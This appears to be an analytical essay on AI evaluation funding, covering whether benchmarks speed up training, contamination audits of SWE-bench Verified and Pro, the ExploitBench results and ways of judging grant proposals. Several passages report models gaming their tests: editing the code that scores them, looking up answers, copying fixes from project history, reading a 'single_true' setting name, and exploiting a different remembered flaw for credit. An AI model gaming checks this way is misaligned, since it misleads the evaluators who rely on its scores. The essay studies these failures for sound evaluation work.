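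One person replied that a funder can reasonably pay for the helpful part of a researcher's work, especially when it is easy to see whether the researcher delivered it. They accepted that a benchmark could speed up research by giving people a target, but expected it mostly to replace other benchmarks that would have done this equally well, while its value for understanding AI would be new. They were still mildly sceptical of the grants because they suspected the benchmarks would be underwhelming. Another participant hoped the grants would draw academics into AI safety, and thought they would be worth the money if ten people joined the field but probably not if only one did.

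The discussion focused on the agents the professors were building and on benchmarks as targets. It did not consider that researchers might use the method for making test tasks to make training tasks as well. The Berkeley grant, which the critic had not mentioned, is the clearest link between the programme and such training tasks, but neither the grant description nor SWE-Gym's acknowledgements show that Open Philanthropy's money paid for SWE-Gym. The concern about agents also had some basis, since Nvidia used OpenHands in its training, as did Pan and colleagues.

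### Whether SWE-bench counts as a whole-task test

A defender of whole-task tests could accept this history but argue that SWE-bench is closer to a component-skill test. The human repairs in it change only 33 lines of code on average, and somebody else has already found and described the fault. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that pass the tests. All this falls well short of the consequential, hours-long work that Open Philanthropy had in mind. If SWE-bench is closer to a component-skill test, its use in training is what we should expect if the claim about acceleration is right.

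SWE-bench tasks cover only a small part of a programmer's job, but they are useful for training because programmers have left a large archive of finished work, software can grade new attempts, and each attempt is cheap. Pan and colleagues put the cost at $1 or more per task with a leading model. Longer programming jobs can have all three properties, although each attempt will cost more.

Developers are already training on longer jobs. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a project with the Chinese technology company Tencent, used reinforcement learning to train a model on 3,675 tasks. In each task, an agent has to write an entire software project, usually from scratch, and hundreds or even thousands of tests then check the result. After training, the model's score rose from 25.7 to 33.1 on NL2Repo-Bench, a separate set of 104 such projects, and from 48.4 to 54.7 on another set of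 50.

Longer tasks can give a model more to learn from. About 60% of SWE-bench tasks have only one failing test that the repair must make pass, which leaves little room for partial credit. A whole project may have hundreds of such tests. Cui and colleagues kept a second copy of each project and ran the tests there whenever the agent changed the code. They rewarded changes that made more tests pass and penalised those that broke something. Standard GRPO, which rewarded only the final result, raised the score on NL2Repo-Bench to just 28.0.

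When software tests supply the gradual scores that Open Philanthropy wanted, developers can use those scores for training with little added time. In Cui and colleagues' experiments on shorter repairs, checking the intermediate results added about two seconds to an attempt that otherwise took several minutes.

Writing a project from a description is a much larger share of a programmer's job than a 33-line repair. It is still not the whole job, because somebody else has decided what to build, and code that passes the tests may be hard to maintain. The defence therefore holds for SWE-bench, but it does not show that fuller software tests would be hard to train on.

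It is less clear whether training on fuller tasks also improves other abilities. Fu and colleagues tested their OpenSWE models on subjects outside software. The larger model's score rose from 60.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500, a set of math problems, and from 20.3% to 25.0% on a set of science problems. On trivia questions, which mainly test memory, it gained less than three points. The researchers suggest that repairing software gives a model practice in planning and breaking problems into steps, which helps in mathematics.

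The researchers started with base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and trained them to imitate GLM-4.7. The models may simply have picked up general habits of reasoning that they could have learned from GLM-4.7's work on almost any subject. The comparison does not rule this out, because it did not include a model trained to imitate GLM-4.7 on tasks unrelated to software.

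OpenSWE also consists of issue repairs, so its results cannot show that training on longer tasks transfers more broadly than training on short ones. Cui and colleagues' experiments cannot show this either, because they tested each model on the same kind of task it had trained on. Broader transfer is plausible, since longer tasks require more planning and recovery from mistakes, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that training on short mathematics problems did not transfer well. If longer tasks do transfer more broadly, a realistic software test with an automatic grader would be more useful for training than an isolated puzzle, which is the opposite of what the claim about acceleration predicts.

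Training environments may be harder to build this way in other fields. There is no public archive of thousands of attacks on company networks, each with a working copy of the network. Freelance designers have produced plenty of finished work, but no program can reliably tell whether a client would accept a new design. A funder can ask whether a proposed test draws on a large archive of completed jobs, and whether software could grade new attempts at similar jobs. If the answer to both is yes, publishing the method may help developers even if every test task stays secret.

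## Reading a score after developers have trained on similar tasks

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). By then the tasks had been public for years, and researchers had used the same method to make thousands of training tasks. Anyone who uses such scores to judge risk therefore has to work out what a rise means. The model may remember the tasks, have become better at this particular kind of test, or have become better at programming, and more than one of these can be true at once.

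### What each explanation implies for risk

A high score that comes from contamination is a poor guide to how the model would handle tasks it has never seen. But in cybersecurity, memorization can itself be dangerous, because a model that remembers how to exploit a known flaw can help attack any computer without the update that fixes it.

A model can also pick up habits that earn points on a test but are useless elsewhere. In November 2025 the US standards agency NIST collected examples of models changing the code that scored them, looking up benchmark answers online, and finding later versions of a SWE-bench Verified project in the project's own history. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that only one was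 right, because the name of a setting on the test computer included "single_true". Points earned this way overstate the danger, since a real target comes with no such clues.

If training has given a model the ability that a test is meant to measure, the danger is real. A model that learned to break into real networks by practising on a thousand simulated ones still threatens the owners of the real networks. Training on similar tasks is therefore a reason to check whether a high score reflects memory rather than ability, but not a reason to dismiss the score. Wrongly dismissing it leaves people exposed, whereas wrongly trusting it leads to unnecessary precautions.

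### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. In one task, a repair could pass only if it included a function called "get_annotation", a name that a programmer working from the description would have no reason to choose. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the description asked for. One description covered a single mathematical fault, but the tests also covered two others. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

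Flawed tests usually understate models' ability, but they also make memorized knowledge more useful. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks from the description, a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added six percentage points to its score. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not state explicitly. The model's written reasoning mentioned that setting and roughly when the project had introduced it.

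OpenAI then tested directly whether models remembered the tasks. For each task, it had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, human-written fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed that was not already in the question. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

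All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the exact repair and details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the code. GPT-5.2 produced a repair from a fragment of the description.

This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it does not show how much of their scores came from memory. OpenAI published examples without counting the affected tasks. A model that can reproduce a fix from memory might also have been able to work it out, and the questions used to test for memorization may have missed other fixes a model had memorized.

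Hints make some of the examples less convincing. GPT-5.2 was given the hint that the software should not query a database when the username is missing, which nearly describes the repair. But it also added a password check, which was not in the hint. OpenAI acknowledges that the three models probably differ in ability, so the results cannot show which developer's training data was most contaminated.

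### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent contamination in *SWE-Bench Pro*. They took its 731 public tasks from projects whose licences restrict how companies can reuse the code, hoping this would keep the code out of training data. Another 276 tasks use private code from start-ups, and 858 more are held out. When OpenAI tried its questioning method on Pro, it found fewer signs of memorisation and no complete copy of a repair.

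OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (dated 8 July 2026 in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*) reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated each one, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30%.

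These figures are consistent only if models passed some of the broken tasks. If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could score above 73% by the agents' count or 66% by the engineers' count, yet the best score was 80.3%. Some tests accepted incomplete work, but the engineers saw this as the main problem in only 9.4% of the public set, which is too few to explain the gap between 66% and 80.3%. Models may have passed other broken tasks by guessing what the tests required, remembering it or finding a shortcut. Some of the tasks may also have been less broken than the reviewers thought.

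The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro in June because some models took a shortcut, copying the solution from the project's history. Replacing Pro with another test raised OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 points in the company's ranking of coding agents, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI had an interest in discrediting Pro because Codex had scored only 31 on it, but Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for its own reason.

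### Why subtracting one score from the other does not work

Comparing a model's scores on Verified and Pro does not measure contamination, because the tasks are so different. In Deng and colleagues' tests in September 2025, the best model solved 43.6% of Pro's public tasks. (OpenAI's starting figure of 23.3% is lower, presumably because it comes from a different set-up.) The best Verified score at the time was about 75%, but memory may not explain the gap of more than 30 points.

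The human-written solutions to Pro's tasks change 107 lines across four files on average, while 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro also covers several programming languages, while Verified uses only Python. Because of these differences, a model with no memory of either benchmark would probably do worse on Pro. However, Pro's tasks also come with a list of requirements and the names that the tests expect, which makes them easier.

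The gap later almost disappeared, with top scores of 80.9% on Verified in February 2026 and 80.3% on Pro by July. Models could have improved at longer tasks, become familiar with Pro or found its loopholes, so the smaller gap does not mean that they had forgotten Verified.

Comparing scores on Pro's public and private tasks has the same problem. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones, which come from start-ups, but the start-ups' code may be harder to work with. The 858 held-out tasks are a better comparison because Deng and colleagues built them from other projects to resemble the public ones. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on these, familiarity probably raised its public score.

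### Training on questions of the same kind

Even a well-matched held-out set cannot settle whether a model has gained a broad ability. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, studied benchmarks that come in two parts, a training split for developers to learn from and a test split for measuring the result. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a small Qwen model on the training split and another on the test questions themselves. Both copies then took the test. The results for the larger of their two Qwen models were:

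| Benchmark | Before training | After the training split | After the test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (mixed mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Training on the actual test raised scores barely more than the other training did. The researchers measure this as the difference between the two trained scores, divided by the score after training on the test split. For HeadQA, that is (75.6 − 75.2) / 75.6, or about 0.5%.

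Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good score on unseen questions is no longer enough to show that a model can generalise. The result also suggests that memory contributed little, because the copy that had never seen the test did just as well. It does not show whether training taught the model medicine or only how to take this kind of exam. Training on just a tenth of the HeadQA training questions raised the score to 72.9%, which suggests the model learned how to take the exam, because it is unlikely to have learned that much medicine from so few questions.

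The result means that publishing a large set of practice questions may help a developer about as much as publishing the test.

The researchers added three stress tests to find out how far the gains extended:

- They trained copies of the models on mathematics problems of different difficulty. On the hardest new problems, the smaller model scored 32.5% after practising on the easiest level and 47.5% after practising on the hardest. For the larger model the difference was only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance.
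- They trained the larger model on 2,000 closely related problems. It gained 7.25 points on the most similar new problems, but the benefit shrank as the problems became less similar, and it lost 2.5 points on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the steady decline is more convincing than the small loss at the end.
- They changed a rule in each problem, for example by telling the model to add and subtract before multiplying. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%, often because it applied the usual rule.

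The last result shows that a model can score high and still have rigid habits, but it does not show that reinforcement learning caused them, because the comparison includes only trained models. The study also used small models and no programming tasks, so its numbers should not be applied to SWE-bench.

### Checks that separate the explanations

No single check distinguishes all three explanations, but each predicts different results:

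| Check | The model remembers the tasks | It has learned the format or the grader | It has gained the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh or held-out tasks of the same kind and difficulty | Score falls | Score holds | Score holds |
| The same tasks in disguise | Score falls | Score may fall | Score holds |
| Tasks in a new format that need the same ability | Score falls | Score falls | Score mostly holds |
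| People judge the results | They may accept the work | They reject much of it | They accept it |

The simplest way to check whether a model is relying on memory is to test it on tasks that arose after its training. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automatic system that keeps collecting new software repair tasks. It also warns that teams often tune their agents' instructions and supporting software on SWE-bench tasks. An agent's score can therefore drop on fresh tasks because the agent was tailored to the old ones, even if the model did not memorize them. The new tasks may also be harder, so a builder should run older models on both sets to compare their difficulty.

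Disguising old tasks avoids most of the difficulty problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, rewrote the descriptions of SWE-bench Verified tasks, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the fault. The software still behaved the same way and had the same fault. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them the most.

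The researchers then applied the same disguises to repairs made after the models' release. The models needed more steps, but their scores did not fall, so the disguises probably had not made the tasks much harder. Familiarity therefore seems to account for some of the Verified scores. Part of that familiarity may be useful knowledge of popular projects, which a human programmer would also have. In a separate exercise, where the models could not see the code, people judged that each model recalled something specific about more than 65% of the tasks.

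Test builders can also check for memorisation by comparing a model's answers with the original solutions. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a test of writing whole programs, measures the share of 12-word sequences in a model's code that also appear in the original, counting symbols as words. The overlap exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and on none for eight other models. *DDBench* (2026), which tests repairs to systems that run across several computers, found no strong sign of memorisation in 204 successful repairs, 44 of which shared no line with the original. This check takes little effort, but it misses cases where a model remembers the idea behind a solution and writes it differently.

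Test builders can catch models that exploit the grader by including impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. NIST reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic tried this, and that some leading models cheated on most of the tasks. People can also inspect work that passed, as maintainers did in METR's merge study. OpenAI now favours human grading and private tasks written by experts, as in GDPval, although it acknowledges the cost.

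### ExploitBench and its refreshed version

These distinctions matter most for dangerous abilities. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model receives the faulty code and the official fix, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is the ability to run any code the attacker wants. When the test appeared in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview got that far on 18 of the 41. Lee and Brumley made the test's code public.

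By September, OpenAI was reporting scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refreshed version uses 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded on these 39.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. A limit on the number of steps had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% with fewer limits.

One case from the original version shows why OpenAI suspected contamination. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw from memory and used that to take control. The grader gave full credit, even though the test was not meant to reward this. ExploitGym, another benchmark OpenAI used, guards against this problem by having an AI judge confirm that the attack used the right flaw. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%.

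But the 61-point drop from 100% to 39% does not measure contamination, partly because OpenAI scored the two versions differently. On the original, it combined the progress from five attempts at each flaw, so one full success in five was enough for Astra to get full credit for that flaw. On the new version, 39.0% seems to be the average success rate per attempt, since counting how many of the 20 flaws Astra solved would give a multiple of 5%.

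If every new flaw were equally difficult, a model that succeeds in 39% of attempts would exploit about 92% of the flaws at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.61⁵). If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on others, the figure would stay at 39%. Astra's result would therefore be between 39% and 92% if it were scored like the original. Some of the new flaws may also be impossible to exploit fully, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%.

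The refreshed test is nonetheless strong evidence of real ability. Astra could not have remembered the flaws, because nobody had disclosed them when its training data ended. It succeeded more than three times as often as its predecessor, even though the predecessor had fewer limits. The original version did not show the size of that improvement because Astra had reached the top of the scale. During the new test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Irregular concluded from its own challenges that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

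The 100% score was contaminated, so the 39% is the better guide to how Astra handles a newly disclosed flaw. An official who dismissed the danger because of the contamination would still have been wrong, because even the lower rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. The 39% will not stay a clean measure for long, since later models may train on reports of the same 20 flaws. A grant for a test like this should therefore pay for new flaws with each generation of models, and for testing older models on those flaws under the same scoring rule.

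## Judging a proposal: three worked comparisons

A funder reading a proposal has no scores to interpret, because the test does not exist yet. Most proposals still contain enough to answer seven questions:

1. Which decision would the result change? The proposal should name who would decide, by when, and what score would change their minds.
2. Could tests of the parts answer the same question? They can if the model fails at a skill the job requires. Once it passes them all, only the whole job will do.
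3. Who or what grades the attempts, and does that grader examine the result that matters?
4. What does one attempt cost, including the grading?
5. How many tasks are there, and how easily could somebody make more by the same method?
6. What will the builder publish? It could be the tasks, the grader, records of attempts, the method, or only the results.
7. What would developers do without the test, and what would outsiders still learn?

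The questions about the decision, the parts and the grader come first because a test that informs nobody does not justify any acceleration. If the answers are poor, there is no need to ask the rest.

A commenter on the announcement of Open Philanthropy's second call for proposals, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, wrote that nobody could base a decision on tests like Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that such results already feed into developers' safety policies and proposals for regulation, but agreed that the tests must become harder and more robust before anyone relies on them. According to the call, the British and American government institutes used Cybench when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Their use of the test doesn't show that its results affected a decision, so an applicant should be able to describe a score that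 would have led to a different choice.

### Three invented proposals

The three proposals below are illustrations. Nobody has submitted them.

- **Office tasks.** The builder wants to make 3,000 short jobs in simulated business software, such as filing an expense claim or updating a customer record. A program grades each attempt, and an attempt costs $0.50.
- **Complete projects.** The builder wants to commission 15 pieces of work, such as a market study or a company's annual accounts, each of which takes a professional about a week. People in the profession judge whether a client would accept the result. An attempt costs $1,000.
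- **Expert exam.** The builder wants to write 500 multiple-choice questions on laboratory work with viruses. An answer key grades them. Suppose each answer costs five cents.

A labour ministry would use both the office tasks and the complete projects to decide whether to pay for a large retraining scheme, which it will do if AI agents can do more than half of this kind of work. The exam would help a developer that has a month to decide how strictly to guard a new model.

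| | Office tasks | Complete projects | Expert exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 3,000 | 15 | 500 |
| Grader | Program | People in the profession | Answer key |
| One attempt | $0.50 | $1,000 | $0.05 |
| One attempt at every task | $1,500 | $15,000 | $25 |
| 64 attempts at one task | $32 | $64,000 | $3.20 |
| 64 attempts at every task | $96,000 | $960,000 | $1,600 |

The office tasks would give a precise score, with a margin of error of less than two percentage points if a model passed half of them. But the ministry wants to know whether an agent can do a job, and adding more expense claims wouldn't test whether it can work out what a client needs. The ministry would learn much only from a low score, because an agent that often gets customer records wrong is unlikely to replace the person who keeps them.

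The number of office tasks is also a warning sign. With 300 tasks, the margin of error would be about six points, which is small enough for most decisions. Unless the ministry needs separate results for many occupations, the other 2,700 would add much more to the test's value for training than for measurement.

The complete projects come much closer to measuring what the ministry wants to know, but 15 is a small sample. If an agent completed six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar projects would run from about 16% to 68%, which includes the ministry's threshold of one half. The agent would need to complete at least 12 of the 15 for the whole interval to be above one half. The builder and the ministry should agree on that number before the test. If they find 12 too demanding, they need to add projects rather than repeat the same 15.

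The exam would give the developer an answer within a day. But models already outscore virologists on such questions, and most beginners in the Active Site trial failed in the laboratory with or without AI, so another high score would change little. The exam would be more useful if its questions came from the mistakes that stopped those beginners.

The last two rows of the table show what training would cost. The exam is the cheapest to train on, but a large developer could also afford one pass through either set of work tasks. A pass would cost $96,000 for 3,000 office tasks and $960,000 for only 15 projects. Experts would also have to judge 960 attempts at the projects, which would take one person about four years if each judgment took a day.

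On these terms, the complete projects are the best use of the money. The office tasks are a poor use of it, mainly because the ministry would learn so little from them. A private set of 300 could still be worth paying for as a cheap way to find out when agents are good enough to try the projects. The exam could also be used to screen for a laboratory trial, provided the builder keeps most of the questions private and somebody has agreed to pay for the trial.

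### What a cheaper grader would change

The verdict on the complete projects depends heavily on the cost of human grading. Suppose grading accounts for $900 of the $1,000 cost of each attempt, and the builder replaces the human graders with an AI model that costs $10 per attempt. Each attempt would then cost $110, and 64 attempts at every project would cost about $106,000, close to the figure for the office tasks.

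Even then, 15 projects at $7,040 each would be poor training material. The greater risk is that a developer would copy the grader and use it on thousands of its own projects. If the grader were accurate, publishing it could help developers more than publishing all 3,000 office tasks, because they can already buy office tasks but have few reliable ways to score a market study.

An inaccurate grader would be less useful to developers and would also mislead the ministry. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on freelance projects, and the judge accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did. This means people rejected roughly two-thirds or more of the work the judge accepted.

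The builder could use both AI and human graders. In an early round of tests, UK AISI had an AI model grade some answers and, where necessary, compared its grades with human grades on a subset. An AI model could grade every project attempt, and people could then check everything it accepted and a sample of what it rejected. Ten attempts at each project would cost $150,000 with human graders alone. If the AI grader accepted 30 of the 150 attempts, and people checked those 30 and 15 of the rejected ones, the cost would fall to $57,000.

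If humans do the grading, the funder can worry mainly about whether the projects are good enough, but using an accurate AI grader for the same tasks makes the grant unsafe unless the grader stays private.

### What developers would do without the test

Developers already pay for tasks like those in the office proposal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the data company Mercor bought Deeptune, which had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years and was supplying leading developers. Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* describes talks that would value Fleet, another seller of training environments, at around $750 million.

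At the usual market prices, 3,000 tasks would cost between $600,000 and $6 million. If Anthropic spends $1 billion a year on environments, a sum it has reportedly discussed, publishing the tasks would save it at most about two days' spending. If it spends $50 million, publishing them would save it between four days' and six weeks' spending. Spending is only a rough guide to progress, but these figures suggest that another set of ordinary office tasks would not speed up a leading developer much.

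People who defend public benchmarks in online discussions add that developers already have plenty of internal tests whose results they keep private, so a public test mostly informs everyone else. One opponent replied that benchmarks have been one of the main ways of improving AI for more than a decade. They also thought that people concerned about safety should work on other things, since somebody else would make benchmarks anyway.

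If somebody else would build the same test anyway, paying for it causes little extra acceleration but also adds little information. Grants are therefore best spent on tests that nobody else has much reason to build, such as those with private tasks and independent human graders. The market probably won't supply many such tests, because customers mostly ask sellers for training environments.

The case against the defenders is that developers can have plenty of money and still lack good tasks. Barber and Denain heard that finding experts is fairly easy, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. One researcher complained that many copied websites are too faulty to be useful. A founder said that only the difficulty of making enough good tasks limited the company's revenue. Mechanize tells job applicants that a task designer has to predict what a model will overlook and where it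 will take shortcuts that a careful engineer would not. People who build good tests need the same skill, and those who have built widely used benchmarks may be the best at making environments.

Mechanize's three founders moved from measuring AI to training it. They had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that had received money from Open Philanthropy. Announcing the company, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said it would make simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data in order to automate the entire economy. They wanted the simulations to cover "the full scope of what people do at their jobs", including long tasks without clear criteria for success, work with colleagues, and interruptions. Their choice of whole jobs as a training target counts against the idea that developers mainly want tests of isolated skills.

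The company also publishes tests. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队* (2026) describes one from May 2026, in which an agent has 24 hours to write a program that imitates a Game Boy Advance handheld console. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was discussing paying about $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology and the right to hire some of its specialists. That is 60 times what Open Philanthropy granted under its 2023 call. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reports that Mechanize had about 35 people. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Google has since completed a deal and that Besiroglu has joined Google DeepMind.

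The price suggests that people who can build good environments are scarce, although Google was also paying for technology and trying to catch up with its rivals in coding.

People argued at length on an online forum about the founding of Mechanize. Critics were upset that money meant for AI safety had supported people who now wanted to speed AI up. Defenders answered that the founders had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk, that Epoch had never been a safety organisation, and that nobody had shown they broke a promise. One participant doubted that the company would matter, since most start-ups with grand aims fail. Google's interest in Mechanize makes that doubt less plausible, but it does not show how much the company has accelerated AI, or whether its founders needed their time at Epoch to do it.

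Both sides of the debate about counterfactuals can be right. Another 3,000 ordinary tasks would make little difference to a company that already buys them by the thousand, but a skilled builder or a new method could make a large difference. A grant that keeps such a builder working on private tests takes that person out of the training market for a while. If a grant instead trains a newcomer who then leaves to sell environments, it adds a builder to that market. There is no good data on which happens more often. One participant in the Mechanize argument concluded that funders should examine the whole organisation's work as well as its proposal. That seems sensible, although a grant agreement can't stop people from changing jobs.

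### How the funder's requirements changed

Open Philanthropy published its second call in early 2025, before it became Coefficient Giving. By then, developers and governments were discussing "if-then commitments", promises to take a step, such as pausing training, if a model reaches a certain level of ability. These depend on tests that can detect that level. The funder worried that existing tests were too easy, and that good results on them could not establish that a model was dangerous. It wanted tests on which a high enough score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

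| | 2023 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mass automation, large-scale harm or much faster research | Abilities that could lead to a global catastrophe |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours for a typical professional | Ideally days or more for a world-class expert |
| Private tasks | Not required | The builder keeps a representative set unpublished |
| Gradual scoring | A priority | A bonus |
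| Randomised trials with people | Left to a companion call | Planning for them is eligible |
| Size of grant | $0.3 million to $3 million | $0.2 million to $5 million |

The 2025 call is also more specific about what to measure. Coefficient Giving prefers a test of cyberattacks to a test of general programming, and ideally one that concentrates on the steps where an attacker is most likely to get stuck. It welcomes tests of separate steps for telling weak models apart, but to get a high score, a model must work out the steps and combine them without help.

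This focus should reduce acceleration in some fields, because fewer customers pay for skill at attacking networks than for skill at office work. But AI research comes first on the funder's list of dangerous abilities and is also one of the abilities developers most want to improve.

The private tasks are meant to reveal contamination, and the funder did not present them as a safeguard against acceleration. It asked separately for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous abilities into optimisation targets, so it evidently considered that problem unsolved.

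Some of the call's optional features could make the problem worse. They include gradual scores, feedback from automatic graders while an agent works, and compatibility with widely used testing software. These features help testers find out what an agent can do, but they would also save work for a developer that wanted to train on the tasks.

Only one of the three invented proposals, the complete projects, would have suited Open Philanthropy's 2023 call. None would suit its 2025 call, because the office tasks and the projects have no clear connection to a catastrophe, and the exam does not test an agent. Open Philanthropy might still have paid for a study comparing the exam with laboratory results, because it wanted to learn when cheap tests can show that an expensive one is needed.

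If the 15 projects were in AI research, they would fit the 2025 call well. They would also be the hardest case to judge, because the tasks would be unusually useful both for assessing danger and for training. Using human graders and keeping the projects few and private would matter much more than they do for market studies.

### Limiting reuse without losing outside scrutiny

In the slides for the 2023 call's launch webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the presenter wrote that not releasing a benchmark can sometimes reduce the risk of acceleration. Publishing a benchmark makes it easy for others to turn its tasks into training material. For example, Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public collection of training environments, has offered bounties for new ones, including some based on well-known benchmarks.

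Keeping tasks private prevents this and keeps scores cleaner, but it also hides mistakes in the tasks. OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-bench Pro because it could read the tasks, and it judged about 30% of them broken. If 30% of the complete projects were impossible, even a perfect agent could finish only 10 or 11 of the 15, short of the 12 the ministry was waiting for, and nobody outside would know why. A grant should therefore pay a second professional to complete each project without seeing the first solution, and an independent reviewer to read all the tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

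Developers may also have access to tasks described as "private". Coefficient Giving mentions in a footnote that OpenAI had access to the unpublished problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Testing a model on a developer's servers also sends the tasks to that developer. The builder should list everyone who will hold a copy and get the developer's written agreement not to train on what it receives. The 2025 call asks for research into technical ways to run an outside test without revealing it to the developer, but says this will need significant breakthroughs.

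When people do the grading, developers have no grading program to copy. But outsiders also cannot rerun the grading, and experts often disagree, as the maintainers in METR's study did. Having a second person grade one attempt at each of the 15 projects would add $13,500 per model. The builder could then publish how often the two graders agreed, which would give readers some idea of how far to trust the score.

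A builder can also publish results and withhold everything else. This stops developers from copying the tasks, but they can still use the scores as a guide if they can submit new versions of a model whenever they like. Repeated entries also make the results less reliable. An agent that completes each project 40% of the time has about a 10% chance of finishing nine or more of the 15 by luck. If a developer submitted 20 equally good versions, there would be an 86% chance that at least one scored that high. The builder should limit the number of entries and report all of them.

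Readers of such results have to trust the builder's account of what the agent did. Summaries of the projects, the main reasons for failure and the number of attempts would help them without giving away much. Once leading models complete nearly all the projects, the builder could also replace them and release the old ones. Critics could then check the old verdicts, though too late to affect the decision. Leading developers would gain little from tasks their models already pass, but smaller developers could still train on them.
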